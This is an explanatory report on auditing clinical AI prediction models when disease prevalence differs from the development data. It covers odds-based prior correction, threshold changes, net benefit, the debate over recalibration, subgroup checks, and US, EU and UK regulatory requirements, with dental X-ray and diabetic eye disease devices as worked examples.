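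The guarantee also assumes that the original predictions were well calibrated in the development population. Choi tested the method only in simulations with a numerical outcome. The false-alarm rate was about 3% when the original model was calibrated, 36% when the true variance was twice what the model assumed, and 91% when it was four times as large. If the developer's 69% came from a case-control study that made the model look better than it is, the test could therefore wrongly indicate a change in prevalence.

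Being able to check the results at any time reduces the test's power somewhat. In one simulation, it detected a true shift within 50 observations 96% of the time, compared with 99% for a conventional test with a fixed sample size. A hospital group that runs the test at 20 clinics can expect up to one false confirmation on average. Choi and Dolin et al. both suggest the e-BH procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results.

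The auditor can monitor sensitivity with similar arithmetic, but much more slowly. If the model's sensitivity at the clinic fell from 90% to 45%, the share of unflagged patients who have the disease would rise from 0.2% to 1.2%. To detect that change, the auditor would have to diagnose, on average, 300 or more randomly chosen unflagged patients. At ten a week, this would take more than half a year.

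## Should scores and thresholds be adjusted for the new population?

Even if the first diagnosed alerts support the correction from 69% to 16%, the clinic's software will still display 69%. The clinic could change the scores, change the threshold or leave both alone. Either change takes one multiplication, but whether it is correct depends on why the prevalence differs.

### Correcting the odds

Because label shift leaves the likelihood ratio for a patient's inputs unchanged, only the prevalence odds in Bayes' rule need replacing:

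corrected odds = uncorrected odds × (target prevalence odds / development prevalence odds)

Statisticians call this prior correction, because the prevalence is the probability of disease before anyone knows anything about the patient. For the invented model, the ratio of the new odds of disease to the development odds is (1/49) / (1/4), or 4/49. Multiplying a score's odds by this ratio lowers a score of 50% to 7.5%.

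If the scores are left uncorrected, the threshold has to move in the opposite direction. Suppose clinicians want to act on any patient whose risk is 10% or more, which is odds of 1/9. Dividing by the correction factor of 4/49 gives odds of 49/36, or a threshold of 58% on the uncorrected scores. The clinic can correct every score and keep the 10% threshold, or leave the scores alone and set the threshold to 58%, and it will flag the same patients. If it did both by mistake, it would flag only patients with an uncorrected score of 94% or more. Changing the threshold may be the only option with a vendor's closed software, but staff who can see the raw score will still read 69% as the patient's risk.

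In a logistic regression, prior correction changes only the intercept, which the model adds to its weighted inputs to get the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by 4/49 is the same as lowering the intercept by 2.5. The ranking of patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, built the formula into a research tool that estimates whether an infection will resist an antibiotic before the laboratory results arrive. A hospital can enter its own resistance rate. They trained models on three of four US academic centres and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each centre. The correction reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk in 15 of 20 comparisons, from 4.4 to 3.3 percentage points overall. In the five comparisons where the resistance rate differed from the training data by at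 least three points, it helped in four, and the gap fell from 6.1 to 3.7 points. They used each centre's true resistance rate, which a real hospital would know only approximately.

### Choosing the right factor

Under covariate shift, correcting for prevalence makes accurate risk estimates wrong. In the earlier example of two hospitals, high-risk patients had a 40% risk at both, although prevalence was 22.5% at one and 8.5% at the other. Correcting for that difference would lower their score at the second hospital to 18%. If that hospital had a treatment threshold of 20%, it would stop treating these patients, even though their real risk was 40%.

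In simulations by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, no method always performed best. But they think developers should report the outcome risk in their own population, and users should adjust for prevalence before applying a risk equation elsewhere, possibly with a method based on causes.

The ratio of prevalence odds can also correct too little. Suppose the clinic's patients have the same inputs as the developer's, but vaccination has cut everyone's odds of disease by the same factor. The invented model would still flag 26% of them, but only 7% of those flagged would have the disease. Multiplying the model's predicted odds by 4/49 would leave an average predicted risk of 4.2%, twice the true prevalence. The right factor would be about 1/28.

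Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari (2021), in *Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models*, prove that the simple ratio always under-corrects in this situation, and by more when the predicted risks are more spread out. One of their examples is a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Its developers had studied only patients with previous flare-ups, so it overestimated the risk in 571 patients without any. The simple ratio gave a correction factor of 0.403, but the correct factor was 0.358.

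An auditor who knows the local prevalence from a survey or from diagnoses doesn't have to choose between these cases. The auditor can use the model's scores for local patients to find the factor that makes the average corrected risk equal the prevalence. The factor is 4/49 under label shift, 1/28 in the vaccination example, and 1 (no correction) at the second hospital. The auditor can't estimate the prevalence from the model's own outputs, because that estimate already assumes label shift.

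The ratio also depends on the prevalence that the model's scores reflect, which may differ from the one in the developer's report because developers often train on equal numbers of diseased and non-diseased patients. If the invented model's scores reflected a prevalence of 50%, the factor for the clinic would be 1/49, and a score of 50% would mean a 2% risk instead of 7.5%.

Some models have no training data for the task, and so no training prevalence to correct from. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) substitutes such a model's average prediction on development cases. Even with a good starting prevalence, the correction can't raise a risk of exactly 0%, because it multiplies the odds, which are zero.

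Scores from matched studies can need a very large correction. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* used a cohort with four controls for every case to predict low blood sodium in older people. Prevalence was 20% in that cohort, compared with about 0.11% in the population where the model was tested, so an uncorrected score of 50% would mean a risk of roughly 0.4%. The developers corrected the intercept and then evaluated the model at thresholds between 0.1% and 0.5%.

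### A workflow for medical images

Godau and colleagues combined prevalence estimation and correction in one procedure, which they published in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) and extended in *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025). The fullest account is by Godau, in *Lifelong Machine Learning for Biomedical Image Classification*, a doctoral dissertation. The workflow has five steps:

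1. Estimate the local prevalence of each class from the model's outputs on local images.
2. Refit the scores on a small labelled set from the original source. Each image gets a weight, the local prevalence of its class divided by the development prevalence. The refit is bias-corrected temperature scaling, whose added constant for each class is the bias term.
3. Measure performance by expected cost. This adds up the cost of each kind of error, multiplied by how often the model makes it in that class and by the local prevalence of the class.
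4. For each image, choose the answer with the lowest expected cost according to the corrected probabilities.
5. Check the results against local diagnoses.

The first four steps need no local diagnoses.

Many developers would use plain temperature scaling in the second step, which divides the raw outputs by a constant and has no bias term. It can correct overconfidence but not a change in prevalence. A score of 50% has log odds of zero, which division doesn't change, so the score stays at 50% even when the risk at the clinic is 7.5%. A score of 69% can move towards 50% but never below it. In Godau's experiments, temperature scaling failed even with the prevalence weights. Adding the bias term without the weights also failed, because the refit reproduces the old prevalence. Refitting with both worked better than retraining the whole network with the weights, and took much less compute.

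The experiments covered 30 tasks, including chest X-rays, colonoscopy images and brain scans. The researchers trained each model on balanced classes, then resampled the test images so that the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. In the 2023 paper, correction lowered the expected cost by 25% on average. In the later experiments, the reduction was 1% with balanced classes, 18% at a ratio of four to one, 32% at seven to one and 42% at ten to one.

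They also tuned thresholds on development data for accuracy, F1 or the Matthews correlation, and found that these thresholds did not generalise when prevalence changed. The reason is the same as for the 10% rule. If false alarms and missed cases are equally harmful, the best threshold for a calibrated model is 50%, but when prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, the best threshold on the uncorrected scores rises to 92%.

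These results probably show the workflow at its best. The researchers resampled images to change the prevalence, so label shift held by construction. The invented clinic's ratio of 49 to one is also far beyond any they tested. Godau suggests that yes-or-no tasks need roughly 1,000 images to estimate the prevalence and as many to refit the scores. Few developers seem to be thinking about the problem. On average, only 14% of the publications that cited the study's data sets mentioned calibration.

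### Is the adjusted model worth using?

Net benefit shows whether a clinic is better off using the model than treating everyone or treating no one, which a lower expected cost alone does not show. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. At a 10% threshold, each false alarm subtracts one ninth as much as each correctly detected case adds.

Suppose a model gives four different scores, all correct in a development population with 20% prevalence. Label shift then takes the prevalence to 2%.

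| Uncorrected score | Corrected score | Diseased per 1,000 patients | Not diseased per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 8 | 24.5 |
| 50% | 7.5% | 7 | 85.8 |
| 20% | 2% | 2.5 | 122.5 |
| 4% | 0.3% | 2.5 | 747.2 |

With a 10% threshold, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Cases treated | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
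| Treat everyone | 20 | 980 | −88.9 |
| Follow the uncorrected scores | 17.5 | 232.8 | −8.4 |
| Follow the corrected scores | 8 | 24.5 | 5.3 |

The clinic would do better to switch the model off than to use its uncorrected scores. Correcting the scores makes the model worth using but lowers its sensitivity from 88% to 40% at the 10% threshold. Clinicians who find that sensitivity unacceptable must think a missed case is worse than nine false alarms, so 10% is too high a threshold for them. At a 5% threshold, the corrected scores would find 15 of the 20 cases.

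A simpler rule applies to the original invented model, which has two scores. Acting on its alerts is better than treating no one only if the PPV is above the threshold. If an alert means a 16% risk, it is worth acting on at a threshold of 10% but not at 20%, and no correction can change that.

Net benefit also shows how much uncertainty about prevalence matters. If the clinic corrects the four-score model for a prevalence of 2%, using it is still better than treating no one as long as the true prevalence is above about 0.7%. If the true prevalence is 4%, patients with an uncorrected score of 50% have a 14% risk, and the clinic loses about a quarter of the available net benefit by not treating them. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, recommend reporting net benefit at the relevant thresholds and across a credible range of prevalences. Flores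 (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, proposes a single score that averages performance over such a range. This makes it easier to choose between models, but an auditor should still check performance at the worst plausible prevalence.

Recalibration has improved the net benefit of real models. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* describes a test of the Framingham model, an American formula that predicts high blood pressure, on people in a Norwegian health study. The model overestimated their risk, and its net benefit was negative at higher predicted risks. A simple recalibration brought it close to the best of the newly developed models. Gulati and colleagues also found that updating the intercept, the calibration slope or the whole model could substantially reduce the risk that their cardiovascular models did worse than a simple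 policy.

### The case against automatic recalibration

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue against adjusting a model without first asking why its predicted risks are wrong. They imagine a model developed at Hospital A that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Its predicted risks are wrong at Hospital B because pathologists there assess tumours differently, so researchers at Hospital B recalibrate it. If most hospitals work like Hospital A, the original model is still better for them. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's methods, the original will soon be better there too.

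For example, a prostate cancer risk calculator underestimated risk in later patients. Doctors had started taking 12 biopsy samples instead of six, and pathologists had changed how they graded tumours. Family history was also a problem, because the development data came from a trial that recorded it for everyone, while ordinary records may mention it only when a relative had an aggressive cancer. Raising the intercept would correct the average risk, but the model would still give family history the wrong weight.

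Faulty diagnoses can also distort recalibration. The faulty reference standard in the earlier example made the clinic's prevalence look like 4%. If the auditor corrected the four-score model for 4%, an uncorrected score of 50% would become 14% instead of 7.5%. Staff using a 10% threshold would then flag 125 patients per 1,000 instead of about 33, and the net benefit would fall by nearly half. The average corrected risk would be 3.6%, so close to the false prevalence that comparing the two might not reveal the error.

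The opposing argument is that wrong risk estimates harm patients while the hospital investigates. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, warn that poorly calibrated algorithms can mislead clinicians and harm decisions, and they advise considering an update whenever validation finds poor calibration. Swaminathan and colleagues themselves give an example in which a heart attack model's risk estimates are 20 times too low, so a patient with a 40% risk would be told 2% and would miss out on preventive treatment.

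The two positions are closer than they sound, and the statistician Andrew Vickers is listed on both papers. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that recalibration would help in many versions of their hospital example, and that even a partial understanding of the cause can justify an adjustment. The main disagreement is over what to do first. Swaminathan and colleagues doubt that every site can validate its own model, since about 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. But a hospital with a unit that small is also unlikely to have anyone who can trace the causes of miscalibration.

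Whether to adjust depends largely on whether the auditor has a reason beyond the bad results. An auditor who corrects the hypothetical model because the clinic has 2% prevalence instead of 20% can name the cause and test whether label shift is plausible. Raising an intercept only because last month's predictions were too low is a reflex, because the auditor has not identified a cause. Godau notes that Roschewitz and colleagues, who developed a correction for scanner changes, advise against applying it automatically when nobody knows the cause of the shift.

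If the model is already in use and its errors are large but still unexplained, a temporary correction is reasonable as long as the hospital keeps investigating. If the hospital can't tell whether the correction would help, switching the model off is probably safer.

### What to require after an adjustment

The adjusted model still needs a test on separate patients. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) divides the diagnosed local patients into three groups. The researchers use one group to find the shift in log odds that makes the average score match the observed prevalence, then hold that shift fixed. They set the thresholds on the second group and measure performance only on the third. This is difficult for a rare disease, because each group needs its own cases. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues acknowledge that some of their calibration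 figures are too optimistic, because they chose each model's calibration method on the same data they used to report the result.

If the auditor tests the correction sequentially as diagnoses arrive, a test that never reaches its evidence threshold is inconclusive, according to *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026). The correction may be bad, or there may be too few diagnoses. That result doesn't justify keeping the correction indefinitely.

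The clinic can check the alert rate much sooner. Under label shift, the four-score model should flag about 33 patients per 1,000 after the correction. If it flags 80, something other than the prevalence has changed.

The auditor should also check every important subgroup, because a single correction factor for the whole clinic can be wrong for each of them. Suppose half of the clinic's patients are younger, with a prevalence of 1%, and half are older, with a prevalence of 3%, while both groups had a prevalence of 20% in the development population. Correcting for the clinic's overall prevalence of 2% turns a score of 50% into 7.5% for everyone. The real risk at that score is 4% for younger patients and 11% for older ones, so with a 10% threshold the clinic would fail to flag those older patients, even though the average risk for the whole clinic would look about right.

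AUROC can't reveal this problem. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues compared their models' AUROCs by age, sex and neighbourhood deprivation, but a prevalence correction doesn't change the AUROC in any group. The auditor needs each group's calibration and sensitivity at the new threshold, because a higher threshold can affect groups very differently. If most women with the disease had an uncorrected score of 50% and most men with it had 80%, the correction would remove nearly all the alerts for those women and keep those for the men. Cabitza and colleagues advise checking calibration near the threshold in particular, since errors there change what staff do.

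The hospital should record the original scores, the development and clinic prevalences, and the date of the change, so that it can redo the correction if prevalence changes again. If an outbreak raised the clinic's prevalence to 10%, a patient with an uncorrected score of 50% would have a 31% risk, but the software would still display 7.5%.

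## What do regulators and accreditors ask to be shown?

The main American, European and British rules don't require a hospital to show that a model is accurate for its own patients before using it. Regulators mostly deal with the manufacturer, which has to show that its validation patients resemble the model's intended patients as a whole. The invented model could pass that test with its results at 20% prevalence even if five in six of its alerts at the clinic were false. Recommendations for local testing appear mainly in voluntary guidance for hospitals.

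### FDA guidance for device manufacturers

In the United States, a manufacturer needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission to sell a diagnostic program that counts as a medical device. Most AI devices get 510(k) clearance, which legally requires the manufacturer to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market. That equivalence is not evidence that the new device is accurate in any particular population.

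The FDA explains what evidence it would like in guidance documents, which don't bind manufacturers. The most relevant one, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is labelled "Draft – Not for Implementation". It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency put it among its top priorities to finalise in the fiscal year ending September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

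In a passage quoted by MedTech Dive, the FDA recommends that manufacturers first ensure the validation data "sufficiently represents the intended use (target) population". FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) lists more specific recommendations. Manufacturers should validate on data from different sites than the training data and plan subgroup analyses in advance, including by disease variables and clinical site. An auditor could use results by severity to reweight sensitivity for local patients, and results by site to see how much accuracy varies between hospitals.

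But the "target population" here is everyone the device is meant for. If a device is for all adults with chest symptoms, a representative sample might have a prevalence of 8%, which matches neither a specialist centre at 20% nor the clinic at 2%.

The FDA's older guidance for software that marks suspicious areas on scans, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers reader studies, in which doctors read the same images with and without the software. It is final but nonbinding. According to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), the FDA encourages enrichment, for example by adding challenging cases, provided that it doesn't bias the results. An enriched reader study can be a sound comparison of doctors with and without the software, but its PPV doesn't apply to a clinic with a different prevalence. Doctors who expect a lot of disease may also flag more images than they would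 in ordinary practice.

According to DiMe, a manufacturer that relies on foreign data for the same kind of software must justify applying those data to American patients and medical practice. An auditor has to make much the same argument when the data come from another hospital.

### Planned changes to a cleared model

A manufacturer normally has to go back to the FDA before making a significant change to a cleared model. It can instead submit a plan in advance that describes the changes, how it will test each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) covers these plans and updates guidance first finalised in December 2024. The guidance is nonbinding, but Congress wrote the plans into law in 2022, and a manufacturer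 that departs from an authorised plan generally needs new permission.

A plan can include changes that differ between sites, so a vendor could get permission in advance to recalibrate its model at each hospital. An auditor should ask whether the device has such a plan and what it allows, because a vendor without one may be unable to offer the prevalence correction the clinic needs. If there is a plan, the version in use may also differ from the one in the validation report.

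### Disclosure rules for health-record software

Many prediction tools inside health-record software never go through FDA device review, but a different federal rule has applied to them since January 2025. It required developers of certified health-record software that includes a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes", sometimes called a model card. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme, which is formally voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

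Several attributes were close to what an auditor needs, including the intended patients, the relevance of the training data to the intended setting, the results of external validation and the tool's validity in local data. However, developers could mark the external and local results as unavailable, and the list did not include prevalence.

ONC has withdrawn the requirement in its final rule, HTI-5. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Until then, developers of certified software must still make the disclosures. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to keep reviewing their risk management, and with it the certification audits of how they monitor drift.

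ONC's reasons for the removal were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts that clinicians rarely opened the cards but replies that they were mainly for hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal.

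The critics seem right about who the cards were for. But the loss is smaller than it looks, because a developer with no external results could comply by saying it had none. The nondiscrimination rule is a poor substitute because it covers discrimination by characteristics such as race, sex and age, so it may not cover a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in the purchase contract and again with every model update. An auditor should add the items the federal list lacked, above all the prevalence in each validation sample, the severity of the cases and the number of patients each figure is based on. It would also be sensible to save the existing model cards before 28 December.

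### The Joint Commission

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, comes closest to asking for a local test. In 2025 it published guidance on responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group. CHAI describes the guidance as high-level recommendations that include "appropriate local validation" and monitoring. A summary in *JAMA*, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), lists requesting bias data and model cards from vendors, using representative data sets, testing on local data and auditing regularly for bias.

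*Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, explains that the guidance is voluntary and non-binding. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly, which is also voluntary, according to 24x7. A hospital can therefore keep its ordinary accreditation without testing any model on its own patients.

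The instruction to "test on local data" also leaves the auditor to work out how many patients to diagnose and how to choose them. A hospital could run the invented model on 200 local patients, of whom about four would have the disease, and report that it had tested locally. A sensitivity estimate from so few cases would be nearly worthless.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) has the most explicit legal language on matching data to the place of use. Under Article 10, the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must be relevant and sufficiently representative for its intended purpose. They must also take into account, as far as that purpose requires, the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where people will use the system. Most AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body count as high-risk.

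This will be binding on manufacturers, but it does not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act as adopted, it would apply to them from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 10 would not apply to them directly. Manufacturers and hospitals should check the text in force before planning around these dates.

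Article 10 will probably not answer the clinic's question even when it applies. The "setting" is the one in the manufacturer's stated purpose, and the Act doesn't mention prevalence. Hospitals have a narrower duty to make sure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for that purpose.

Until then, the EU's medical device regulations are the binding law. They require manufacturers to define the intended patients, evaluate the device clinically and keep collecting evidence after launch. The regulation for tests on samples such as blood or tissue is unusually specific, listing sensitivity, specificity, predictive values, likelihood ratios and the expected values in normal and affected populations among the measures of clinical performance. If a manufacturer supplies all of these, an auditor has most of the figures needed to apply Bayes' rule.

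### The United Kingdom

Britain has no AI-specific law on how well validation data must match local patients. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), applies general device law, which since June 2025 has included stricter duties on manufacturers in Great Britain to monitor products after sale.

The MHRA is developing AI rules through a reform programme for medical software. The programme includes the AI Airlock, in which manufacturers and the regulator work through difficult evidence questions on real products, and a national commission set up in 2025 to advise on a new framework. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026 British and American officials were still discussing how to regulate generative AI.

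In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada agreed on ten non-binding principles of good machine learning practice. One is that study participants and data sets should represent the intended patient population, and another is that testing should show how the device performs in clinically relevant conditions.

### Reporting and appraisal checklists

Researchers have written checklists that are more specific about patients than most official guidance. No regulator enforces them, but many medical journals ask authors to follow them.

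STARD-AI (2025) extends the 2015 STARD checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Under the 2015 checklist, authors should report how severe the disease was in patients who had it and which other diagnoses the remaining patients had, the two facts an auditor most needs to judge a spectrum effect. They should also state whether they recruited patients consecutively, at random or for convenience, and give the full table of test results against the reference standard, from which anyone can calculate the prevalence in the study.

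TRIPOD+AI (2024), which covers prediction models, asks authors to report the number of patients and outcome events in each data set, and to compare the evaluation patients with the development patients on the important predictors and the outcome. Authors who rebalanced the classes for training should also explain how, and say whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. An auditor needs this information to choose the right correction factor for the local prevalence.

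PROBAST+AI (2025) helps people appraising published models judge whether a study's design and analysis are likely to have distorted its results, and separately whether its patients, predictors and outcome fit their question. The second judgement depends on that question, so a careful study of the invented model at a specialist centre could raise little concern about fit for another specialist centre but a great deal for the clinic.

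A study can follow all three and still provide no evidence of how the AI performs in the clinic. Complete reporting only lets an auditor see how much the study differs from the clinic.

### Reading a real device record

The record for Overjet Periapical Radiolucency Assist, which the FDA cleared in September 2023, is a fairly typical starting point. The software marks dark areas around the tips of tooth roots on dental X-rays. These areas are often a sign of infection. The table compares the software's intended use (as given by Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA records) with what an auditor would need for a new dental practice.

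| Fact | In the intended-use statement? |
|---|---|
| Finding the software looks for | Yes, periapical radiolucencies |
| Type of image | Yes, periapical radiographs of permanent teeth |
| Who uses it, and how | Yes, a dentist, as an aid while reading the image |
| Patients' ages and how they came to the practice | No |
| Share of test images with the finding | No |
| Size or stage of the lesions | No |
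| Test sites and X-ray equipment | No |
| Reference standard | No |
| Sensitivity, specificity and PPV | No |

Under this statement, a root-canal specialist and a general dentist would both be using the device as intended. The specialist sees patients whom other dentists have referred with a suspected infection, while the general dentist takes many X-rays at routine check-ups. If the software had the invented model's 90% sensitivity and specificity, 90% of its alerts would be right at a specialist practice where half the images showed the finding, compared with 32% at a general practice where 5% did.

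The missing facts don't belong in an intended-use statement, but the auditor has a legal basis for asking about some of them. The FDA classes Overjet's software as a medical image analyser, and the regulation for that class requires the labelling to summarise the test data and results, including how the cases were distributed by relevant factors such as lesion characteristics, disease stage and imaging equipment. The auditor should therefore request the full labelling, not just the public summary. The regulation mentions predictive value only as one example of an acceptable accuracy measure, so the auditor may still have to calculate the PPV.

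The auditor should also ask what a study counts as one case. Accuracy per tooth, per image and per patient can differ a lot, because an image shows several teeth and each is another chance for a false alarm. Since the dentist reads alongside the software, a study may report the accuracy of dentists using the software rather than that of the software alone.

IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, shows why omitting prevalence matters. When the FDA authorised it in 2018, the agency announced a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5% from a study of 900 patients with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The announcement described the setting well but gave neither the prevalence nor the PPV. In the published trial, 198 of the 819 patients analysed (24%) had the disease. The program flagged 173 of them and 65 of the others, giving a PPV of 73%. The investigators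 had enriched the sample with patients more likely to have the disease.

At a clinic where 5% of patients with diabetes had undiagnosed eye disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 30%. An auditor could estimate this from the announced figures and the clinic's own prevalence, but the estimate assumes that the clinic's cases are as easy to detect as the trial's. The trial's higher prevalence of 24%, which the announcement left out, is a reason to doubt that assumption.
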